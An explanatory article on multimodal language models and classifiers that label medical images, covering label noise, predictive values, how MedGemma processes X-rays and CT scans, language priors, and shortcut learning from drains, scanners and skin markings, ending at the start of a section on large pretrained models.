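# Medical image classification with large language models and the risks of treating pattern-matching outputs as diagnoses

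## What separates an image label from a diagnosis

Medical image classification assigns a category, usually the name of a disease, to an X-ray, scan or photograph. Specialised programs did this first, and multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, now do it too. A user uploads a picture, types a question and gets the name of a disease, usually with a fluent explanation. The name comes from statistical associations the model learned in training. The risk is that a doctor or patient will mistake it for a diagnosis, which needs more evidence than an image usually holds.

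Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough. A doctor orders a chest X-ray, and a model labels it "pneumonia". What does the doctor still have to find out before treating him?

Under the American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), the standard diagnosis requires clinical signs and symptoms plus an image that confirms inflammation in the lung's air sacs. An X-ray can supply only the image. The doctor has to judge whether the patient's illness looks like an infection or whether something else, such as fluid from a failing heart, explains the shadow on the film. The doctor also has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics, which have no effect on viruses. The guideline's panel found that no available combination of clinical, radiological and laboratory features reliably separates viral from bacterial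 pneumonia, so it bases its advice partly on medical history. For patients who are well enough to go home and test positive for a respiratory virus, it suggests giving antibiotics if they have other illnesses and withholding them if they don't. The panel rates the evidence for both suggestions as very low in quality.

Doctors also misdiagnose pneumonia without AI. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,385 adults whom emergency doctors in Hannover had initially diagnosed with pneumonia. By discharge, only about half still had that diagnosis. Of the others, 297 turned out to have a different lung condition, 150 a heart condition and 95 a kidney condition. The hospital is a transplant centre with unusually complicated patients, so diagnoses may change less often at an ordinary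 hospital. In *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, researchers judged the diagnosis inappropriate in 12% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in Michigan. Among the inappropriately diagnosed patients, those who received a full course of antibiotics had more adverse events from the drugs.

### Findings, labels and diagnoses

A finding is something visible in an image. The white patch on the man's X-ray, which radiologists call an opacity, is a finding that may have several causes. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain the finding in this patient, ranked by likelihood. A diagnosis is the conclusion a clinician reaches and is prepared to act on after weighing the finding against the history, the examination and other tests.

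A label is the word that a dataset or model attaches to an image. It may name a finding ("opacity") or a disease ("pneumonia"), but the label alone does not show how much evidence supports it.

The datasets behind medical AI mix findings and diagnoses. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations. Most of the labels name findings, but the team added "pneumonia", "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to mark images that suggested infection. The Radiological Society of North America's Pneumonia Detection Challenge is named after a disease, but its labels describe findings. According to *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs*, the radiologists who annotated that dataset sorted images into normal, abnormal without opacity, and "Opacity", meaning an opacity suspicious for pneumonia.

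The distinction between a label and a diagnosis matters because findings and diseases do not match one to one. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had panels of board-certified radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays and then discuss their disagreements. In one panel, 51 disagreements were about whether an image showed an airspace opacity, as in infection, or oedema, which is fluid in the lung. After discussion, the panel settled on opacity in 20 cases, oedema in 11, both in 15 and neither in 5.

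### Two kinds of system

The older kind of system is a classifier trained for one task. The CheXpert model, a typical example, takes a chest X-ray and returns 14 probabilities, one for each observation on its list. It cannot report a condition outside that list or take into account that the patient has a fever.

A general multimodal language model has no fixed list of labels. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten such models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each was given a patient's history, with or without images, and asked for exactly five diagnoses in order of likelihood. This output has the form of a differential diagnosis, so it is much easier to mistake for a clinician's work than a column of 14 probabilities.

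Several of the general models are commercial products open to anyone with an account, so a patient can ask about a photograph of an X-ray as easily as a radiologist can. The benchmark paper describes the models as "increasingly used in radiological diagnosis", a description that doesn't specify how many of the users are radiologists, other doctors or patients.

### Where the right answers come from

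Researchers score a system of either kind against a set of accepted answers, called the reference standard or "ground truth". *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists the main sources: tissue examined under a microscope, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan and the patient's eventual outcome. When none of these is available, researchers rely on expert readers. Such evidence is easier to get for cancer, because surgeons remove tumours and pathologists examine them. Even so, the *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found that only half of 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging used a definitive standard of this sort.

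Pneumonia is harder to confirm because doctors cannot easily sample the lung. One solution is to combine several weaker pieces of evidence. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had read it as pneumonia, the patient had received antibiotics, later imaging showed improvement, and the patient got better. A negative film needed a negative reading, a clear CT scan (a more detailed X-ray scan) within a day, and no antibiotics. These strict criteria limited the test set to 50 films and excluded every patient whose X-ray looked clear but whose CT scan showed pneumonia, since such a patient meets neither definition. Such patients are not rare. In *Diagnostic accuracy of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin in suspected community-acquired pneumonia adults*, CT revealed an infiltrate, a shadow that may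 mean infection, in 27% of the 73 patients whose X-rays had shown none. It also ruled out pneumonia in 16.5% of the 127 patients whose X-rays had shown an infiltrate.

A panel of experts is the usual compromise. Duggan and colleagues measured how much this helps, on a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect agreement). For airspace opacity, reliability was 0.44 between two individual radiologists and 0.62 between the majority votes of two three-person panels. For oedema the figures were 0.23 and 0.30, and discussion within each panel raised the panel figure to 0.44. Panels are clearly more reliable than individuals, but their agreement on oedema was still limited, and two panels can agree with each other and both be wrong.

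Panels are also expensive, and training a model takes hundreds of thousands of images. So the builders of the large public datasets took their labels from radiologists' existing reports. The CheXpert software searches a report's summary for phrases that name one of the 14 observations, sorts each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per observation.

The first errors come from the labelling software. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the image "Pneumonia". Two radiologists checked 20 images labelled as pneumonia from each of two datasets and agreed with between 15% and 45% of the labels, depending on the reader and the dataset. These samples are small, and the radiologists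 sometimes disagreed with each other. But across all the categories checked, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases.

Better software would fix only part of this. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared a radiologist who labelled the reports by hand, without software, with radiologists who labelled the images. Average agreement was only 0.31 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An intensive-care report may leave out an enlarged heart because it has no bearing on the patient's care that day. Another report mentions "decreased pulmonary edema" because its author had seen yesterday's film, but a radiologist with only today's film sees no oedema. Radiologists write reports to answer a colleague's question, and sometimes the whole answer is that nothing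 has changed. Their reports are not inventories of an image, as Oakden-Rayner (2019) points out in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*.

Labels can also lose the radiologist's uncertainty. In CheXpert's training data, the software marked pneumonia as positive in 4,576 studies and as uncertain in 15,658. If a developer counts the uncertain cases as positive, one of the options Irvin and colleagues tested, the radiologist hedged in more than three-quarters of the examples labeled pneumonia. The model then learns to treat possible pneumonia as pneumonia. Oakden-Rayner warns that if developers also test the model on labels made in the same way, it can score well by reproducing the errors, and nobody will notice.

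### Measuring accuracy

Set the trouble with labels aside and suppose that the reference standard is right. Several measures then describe how well a system does.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative. The American Thoracic Society's panel pooled 11 studies that compared ordinary chest X-rays with CT and found a median sensitivity of 70% and a median specificity of 55% for pneumonia. All the patients in those studies also needed a CT scan, which makes them a difficult group, so the panel warns against applying the figures to everyone with a suspected infection.

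Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. A system that answers "pneumonia" to every film has a sensitivity of 100%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, guards against this because any system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Rafferty and Rajan report a classifier with a sensitivity of 92%, averaged over six labels, in patients over 65 in one dataset. Its specificity was 10%, so its balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as random guessing.

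The man in the emergency department needs a different number. He has a positive result already, and he wants to know whether it is true. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are true, and Bayes' rule gives it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which a system for detecting diabetic eye disease reached 87.2% and 90.7%. Suppose a system with 90% on both measures tests 1,000 people in each of two settings.

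| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 10 |
| True positives (90% of them) | 270 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 700 | 990 |
| False positives (10% of them) | 70 | 99 |
| Positive results that are true | 270 of 340, or 79% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

With the same software and the same error rates, a positive result is right about four times in five among feverish patients on a ward, but only one time in twelve among healthy people having a routine X-ray. The patient's history matters so much partly because the doctor can use it to tell which group the patient belongs to.

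The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. *Application of deep learning methods*, a study of classifiers that separate pneumonia from normal lungs, excluded patients with pulmonary oedema, lung cancer, active tuberculosis or a massive effusion (a large collection of fluid around the lung). Specificity measured that way shows how often the system correctly rules out pneumonia in healthy lungs, but an emergency doctor mostly needs to know how often it does so in patients with pulmonary oedema from heart failure.

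Calibration, finally, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives "80% likely" for a hundred films, about eighty of those patients have the disease. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gives "30%" for every patient on the ward in the table is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. Calibration also does not carry over well from one setting to another. A system that learned on the ward to attach 79% confidence to its positive results would be badly overconfident in the routine clinic, where 8% of them are correct.

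### The dispute over "pattern matching"

Critics often dismiss the output of these systems as "pattern matching". Their objection is that a model has learned which image features tend to accompany the word "pneumonia", and would produce the word just as readily if those features accompanied it for a reason unrelated to infection, such as the make of the scanner. Sánchez comes close to stating this objection by contrasting clinicians, who draw on "illness scripts" (mental summaries that link who gets a disease, what it does to the body and how it shows itself), with AI systems, which draw on "statistical pattern associations". Sánchez offers the claim about AI systems as a proposition, not as an established result.

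Pattern matching does not by itself separate an image label from a diagnosis, because expert radiologists rely on it for much of their work. In the leading psychological account of diagnosis, which Sánchez summarises, experts move between a fast, intuitive mode built on pattern recognition and a slower, analytical one. Slowing down does not prevent every error. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as mental shortcuts do, and training aimed only at the shortcuts has had inconsistent results.

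I think that the objection succeeds against the slogan.

The practical questions are still what pattern the system has picked up, whether that pattern holds for the doctor's patient, and who checks this.

Oakden-Rayner's review of the ChestX-ray14 dataset shows how image labels can go wrong. Emphysema is a disease that destroys lung tissue, while "subcutaneous emphysema" is a different condition in which air is trapped under the skin. In the review, 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin. A model could match that pattern perfectly and have learned almost nothing about the lung disease.

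Even a correctly identified pattern may mislead in a given patient. An opacity that usually means infection can mean something else in a man with swollen ankles and heart failure. A general language model can take such facts into account if someone types them in, and the benchmark with five ranked diagnoses supplied a written history, taken by a clinician, for each case. If a user uploads only the film, the model has nothing to check the pattern against. A doctor who reads the model's answer first may also check less carefully, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

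In Hannover, senior physicians looked at the X-rays again after patients were admitted, and further test results came in. By discharge, 722 patients diagnosed with pneumonia on admission had a different diagnosis.

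## How a language model names a disease from an image

Suppose the doctor in the emergency department sends the 70-year-old man's chest X-ray to MedGemma 1.5, a small open model that Google released in January 2026, and asks which disease it shows. In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) describe the MedGemma models as starting points for developers to test and adapt. MedGemma 1.5 is a good example because Google has published its design. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 encodes images (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025), so outsiders cannot trace an X-ray through it in the same way.

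### From pixels to words

Software first resizes the film to a square, 896 pixels on each side, which can erase fine detail. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the general model MedGemma is built on, acknowledges that small objects can disappear from high-resolution images. Its remedy is to cut a large image into crops and process each one separately, but this is optional and slows the model down.

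Shrinking an image discards much of the fine detail that distinguishes a sharp picture from a slightly blurred one. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) blurred ordinary pictures and gave them to three models that shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels across. The blur had almost no effect on how often the models' answers followed the image, but it had a clear effect when they applied it after shrinking.

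The resized film then goes to the image encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. It divides the film into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list for each, taking the other patches into account. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, whose architecture MedGemma shares, then averages neighbouring lists until 256 remain. Each of these "image tokens" represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so the averaging could obscure a nodule a few pixels wide. *ResVision* (2026) probed the encoder of another model, Qwen3.8, and found that fine detail fades within a token and that patterns split where two tokens meet.

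The language model can't use the image tokens yet, because each one is a list of numbers that differs in length from the lists the model uses for words and word fragments. A projection layer converts every image token to the length the language model uses, which is 2,560 numbers in this model. The converted tokens then go into the prompt with the words of the doctor's question.

To answer, the model assigns a probability to each of about 262,000 words and word fragments. At the setting Google used for its medical tests, it adds the most probable one to the text, then repeats the calculation. "Pneumonia" appears because it, or its first fragment, had the highest probability at that point, and no separate step checks the name against the image.

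Some of the information the encoder captures never reaches the answer. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers gave MedGemma and its encoder the same skin photographs and the same list of disease names. The encoder alone picked the name that best matched each photograph, and it was right more often than the complete model on all four datasets, by about 10 percentage points on average. On one dataset both scored poorly, the encoder at 28% and the complete model at 17%.

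Some models have no separate image encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of Google's general-purpose model that projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model.

### What a 3D scan loses

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, often hundreds of them, but MedGemma's encoder accepts only two-dimensional colour images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a workaround that feeds in at most 85 slices, or 21,760 image tokens, per question. If the scan has more, the software picks evenly spaced slices. It would drop 215 slices from a 300-slice scan, and a small nodule may lie entirely within the dropped slices.

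The scan's density measurements also have to fit into a colour picture. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000, but each colour channel has only 256 levels. The developers therefore encode every slice three times, once per channel. The red channel covers −1,024 to 1,024, so each level spans about eight units. The green channel covers the soft tissues, from −135 to 215, and the blue channel covers 0 to 80, where fresh bleeding in the brain shows up. Outside these two narrower ranges, differences smaller than about eight units are lost.

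In its own test, Google asked MedGemma 1.5 whether each CT scan showed a given condition. The model answered 61% of these yes-or-no questions correctly. Half the scans showed the condition, so guessing would score 50%.

One response is to build an encoder that processes the whole volume. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ClinFusion*, argue that sampling slices "inevitably sacrifices critical 3D structural information", and their model has a dedicated 3D encoder. It scored 80.2% on one multiple-choice test about 3D scans. The best earlier model of similar size scored 65.7%, even though it receives every slice. But other things evidently matter too, because Gemini 3 Flash, a general commercial model, wrote more accurate reports than ClinFusion on one of the two sets of scans the team used for report writing.

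Supplying more slices doesn't solve the problem either. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that all ten models improved when a few key images were added to the patient's history. When the full scan replaced the key images, as video or a series of frames, all eight models that could process it scored lower, by 5% to 31%. The full scan contains more information, but a radiologist had chosen the key images because they were informative for that case, so much of the search was already done for the models that received them.

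### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train the encoder first, on images paired with text. The training rewards it for matching each image to its own text rather than to the text of other images. This reinforces any feature that helps with the matching, whether or not it is related to the disease. For the first MedGemma, Google's developers continued this training with more than 33 million medical pairs, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). About 32.6 million of the pairs used images of small pieces of microscope slides, and the remaining 635,000 or so used X-rays, scans, and images of skin and eyes.

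Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) made the matching harder in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. Their radiology model, built by the company Harrison.ai, had to reject "hard negatives", descriptions that read almost like the right one but differed in a clinically important way. This makes crude cues less useful.

Next, the language model trains on images and their accompanying text, learning to predict each next word. For X-rays, that text is usually a radiologist's report, so the model learns to write as radiologists do, with the omissions and hedges described earlier. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an encoder trained this way and cautions that it may suppress local details that don't help predict the report.

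Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer questions. Mall and colleagues drew about 18 million conversations from 6.5 million imaging studies and deliberately included rare findings more often than they occur. This helps the model recognise rare diseases, but the frequencies in its training data don't match those in any real clinic. MedGemma learns partly by "distillation", in which it is trained to assign the same probabilities to the next word as a larger teacher model, so it can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

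The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For microscope slides, the developers of MedGemma 1.5 used ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the pathologist's text. If the pathologist wrote "no evidence of carcinoma" and the model writes "evidence of carcinoma", the answer scores well because it matches three of the four words, even though it wrongly reports cancer. *A Medical Multimodal Diagnostic Framework Integrating Vision-Language Models and Logic Tree Reasoning* (2025) instead combines three scores, for a correct diagnosis, consistent logic and agreement between text and image. Neither method rewards the model for stating how likely its diagnosis is to be right.

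### A list of scores and a written answer

The CheXpert classifier outputs 14 probabilities, so a hospital can set its own rules, such as asking for a second reading whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 20%. A language model also computes probabilities, but it normally shows only the words. Its probability for a disease is hard to recover because it is spread over many wordings, such as "pneumonia", "a chest infection" and "probably infectious".

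In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking only yes-or-no questions and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". An ordinary yes-or-no answer implicitly uses a 50% threshold, since the model outputs whichever word is more probable. At that threshold, a larger version of MedGemma labelled every chest X-ray in their CheXpert test as abnormal.

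The model's probabilities helped separate normal films from abnormal ones, even though its labels suggested it could not recognise a normal film. In a random pair of one normal and one abnormal film, the model gave the normal film the higher probability of being normal about 92% of the time. When Wienholt and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a film normal to 0.5%, a value they had chosen on separate images, the model recognised 94.5% of the normal films and still labelled 69.6% of the abnormal ones correctly.

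Asking the model to write a probability worked less well. Averaged over the CheXpert categories, the written probabilities ranked a random pair of films correctly 74% of the time, compared with 82% for the word probabilities. The model generates a percentage in its answer word by word, like the rest of the text, so the percentage is not a readout of the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

A language model can only draw on what it has learned, even without a fixed list of diseases. Mall and colleagues gave Harrison.Rad 1.5 an artificial X-ray of a chest with an apple inside. The model reported a breast prosthesis and kept that answer when challenged.

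### Combining the text with the image

The doctor's question usually contains information too, so the model would assign some answers a higher probability than others even without an image. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the language prior as the probability of an answer given only the text, and measures the image's contribution by how much that probability changes when the image is added.

Bayes' rule, which the previous section used to calculate predictive values, describes how the two sources ought to combine. For two diseases A and B:

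log [P(A | image, question) / P(B | image, question)] = log [P(A | question) / P(B | question)] + log [P(image | A, question) / P(image | B, question)]

The left side is the log odds of A over B given both the question and the image. The first term on the right is the log odds from the question alone. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often patients with A would have an image like this than patients with B. The same calculation works without logarithms, by multiplying the odds from the question by the likelihood ratio.

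Suppose the doctor types that the man has a fever and a productive cough, and this text favours pneumonia over heart failure by 9 to 1. The film shows an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs, which favours heart failure by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 9 × 1/3 = 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. If these are the only two possibilities, the film lowers the probability of pneumonia from 90% to 75%.

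A list of probabilities would show that drop, but the written answer is "pneumonia" in both cases, so the doctor cannot tell that the film pointed towards heart failure. The answer would change only if the film favoured heart failure by more than 9 to 1.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested how four small open models combine evidence, using 2,765 questions in which a written passage and an image supported different answers. None of the images were medical. The researchers measured each model's preference with the passage alone, the image alone and neither, and used these to predict its preference with both. Simply adding the log odds, as Bayes' rule requires if the passage and image are independent evidence, gave a mediocre prediction. Weighting the text and image separately for each model improved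 the prediction a lot, explaining between 69% and 86% of the variation in preferences, depending on the model.

Two of the four models gave images more weight than text, yet they could still follow the text, because a passage that states the answer outright is stronger evidence for a model than an image it has to interpret. Barua and colleagues therefore don't treat a preference for the text as proof that a model neglects images.

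The sum is much worse at predicting individual answers when an image conflicts with the model's prior expectations. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the usual parrot. Clearer images and weaker priors both made the models more likely to answer according to the picture, and the two effects added up in log odds, as the formula implies. But together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in held-out answers across eleven models. The formula is a useful standard for what a model should do and a rough guide to what it tends to do, but a doctor can't use it to explain why a model answered "pneumonia" for a particular X-ray.

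In the extreme case, the image has no effect on the answer. Some of the systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) changed none of their answers when researchers altered the images.

### When the text odds are sound

A doctor who concludes "probably pneumonia" when the X-ray looks more like heart failure may be reasoning well, because the patient's history is also evidence. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) estimated how likely each X-ray label was from the patient's earlier discharge summaries alone. A model that uses such information is doing part of what a clinician does.

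The odds of 9 to 1 are sound if pneumonia is about nine times as common as heart failure among real patients with this history at this hospital, and if the text and the film are separate pieces of evidence. If the doctor pastes in a colleague's reading of the same film, a model that adds that reading to the film counts the film twice.

The same odds can come from an artefact of the training data. The developers may have trained the model on a collection assembled to teach pneumonia, in which the answer to "What does this chest X-ray show?" was "pneumonia" nine times as often as "heart failure". The wording of a stock question has no bearing on what is wrong with the man's lungs. The calculation still gives 3 to 1 and the model still writes "pneumonia", but that answer now contradicts the film, which is the only real evidence.

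The wording of a question is sometimes relevant, but these cases are hard to separate from those where it isn't, because the model receives the same text in both. A doctor who asks "Is this pneumonia?" may have examined the patient and have good reason to suspect it. The same question carries much less information when it comes from a worried patient with a photograph of an X-ray, or from a template that the hospital's software fills in.

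Developers who know that the prior is wrong can correct for it. The method in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) multiplies the score of each answer by how common that answer is where the model will be used, divided by how common it was in training. If pneumonia and heart failure are equally common at the man's hospital, the correction divides the 3 to 1 odds for pneumonia by nine, giving 3 to 1 odds for heart failure, as the film suggested. The correction requires the frequencies in the training data. When those aren't available, the researchers estimate them by feeding the model images of random noise and recording which answers it still favours.

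## Shortcuts learned from scanners, hospitals and patient groups

An image, like the wording of a question, can mislead a model about how likely a disease is. Hospitals X-ray sick and healthy people with different machines and in different positions, and some of the sick already have tubes in their chests. A model trained on those films can learn these differences along with the disease. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

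### Why training rewards shortcuts

One example is a classifier that learns to recognise a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The main sign on an X-ray is often a thin line at the edge of the lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Another X-ray taken while the drain is in place may also be labelled "pneumothorax".

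At each of many thousands of training steps, the software compares the classifier's predicted probability of pneumothorax with the film's label, then adjusts the network so that the same film would score slightly closer to its label. On a film with a drain, the adjustment strengthens every feature that pointed to the right answer, including the drain's tube as well as the pleural line. The label is one word for the whole film, so nothing in the calculation favours the line. If the tube is easier to detect and predicts the label nearly as well, the tube gains more weight.

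Suppose a hospital has chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Of those 100, 80 already have a chest drain. Another 18 of the 900 patients without a collapsed lung also have one, for example to remove fluid. In the extreme case, a model labels X-rays "pneumothorax" based only on whether they show a drain.

| | All films | Films with a drain | Films without a drain |
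|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Collapsed lungs detected | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Correctly called negative | 882 | 0 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 50% | 50% |

The model's balanced accuracy is 89% overall but only 50%, no better than guessing, among patients without a drain, where it misses all 20 collapsed lungs. Plain accuracy would hide this failure. It is 96% for all films and 98% for films without a drain, because only 20 of those 902 films show a collapsed lung.

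Developers normally test the model on a random sample of films held back from training. The sample has roughly the same proportions as the whole set, so about 80% of its collapsed lungs have a drain, and the drain rule scores about 89%. This test shows whether the model has merely memorised its training films, but it can't reveal that the drain rule fails in untreated patients unless someone analyses those patients separately. A bigger test set from the same hospital would only measure the misleading 89% more precisely.

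### Treated and untreated patients

The 80% in the table comes from a real dataset. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the collapsed lungs in the test set and found drains in 80% of cases.

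The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random diseased film above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The classifier therefore did not rely on drains alone, but it did much worse on patients without one. These patients most needed the classifier, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

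The gap could also arise because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) helps to rule out size as the full explanation, because its classifiers gave films with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax even when the patient had no collapse.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where one label covers several kinds of case and the most common kind mostly determines average performance. It can happen even when a model hasn't learned a shortcut. A hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see.

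Software can sometimes find such subgroups. When the team grouped the collapsed-lung films by the classifier's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of a group with many errors and 84% of a group with few. The same method found no useful grouping in a set of bone X-rays. Ordinary audits compare results by attributes in the patient's record, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these audits miss subgroups that differ in an image property that nobody recorded.

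### Hospitals, scanners and ink

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but on only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

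A classifier trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. On the Mount Sinai and NIH test films, a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861.

The classifier scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, so its results don't show that it worked in New York and failed in Indiana. The higher score of 0.931 on the two sets combined came from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor whose patients are all in the same one.

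A network can easily tell which hospital a film came from. A separate classifier identified the source of more than 99.9% of the films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, since its style varies between hospitals. Removing the marker would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

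They also tested the cause by resampling the films so that only the share of pneumonia at each hospital changed. With pneumonia in 5% of the films from each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the two familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is uncertain because the Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The overall amount of pneumonia was the same in both experiments, and the classifier scored higher only because the hospital had become a better predictor of pneumonia.

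A hospital that adopted the original pooled classifier would first notice its false alarms. At a threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity was 70.6% on films from the hospitals it was trained on and 23.0% on films from Indiana, where it caught 38 of the 39 cases and raised about 2,900 false alarms. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold for each test set. A hospital with no labelled films of its own could not do that, and might miss more pneumonia instead.

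Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments' films without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the make of the scanner to help predict the disease.

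In a more extreme case, several early developers of COVID-19 classifiers took all their positive films from one source and all their negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive films, many of them cropped from journal figures, with the negative films of ChestX-ray14. Their classifiers lost half of their performance on films from hospitals in Spain, and simpler networks did no better.

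DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive film and a negative one. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative film rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The test used a single pair of films, but the result is hard to explain if the classifier was relying on the lungs. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

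More careful data collection can help prevent these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19-positive and negative X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

The cleanest experiment used skin photographs, because researchers could add the shortcut without changing the disease. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe. Researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker. Of the 107 harmless moles, the classifier labeled 17 as melanoma without the ink and 58 with it. When they cropped the photographs to the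 mole, the number of false positives fell to three.

The likely cause is that surgeons mark suspicious moles, so ink was more common in the melanoma photographs used for training. Each false alarm may lead to an unnecessary operation.

### Large pretrained models

The classifiers in these studies learned narrow tasks from one or two image collections. Models pretrained on far more varied images still showed signs of shortcuts in tests from 2025 and 2026, although they might be expected to depend less on any one hospital's practices.

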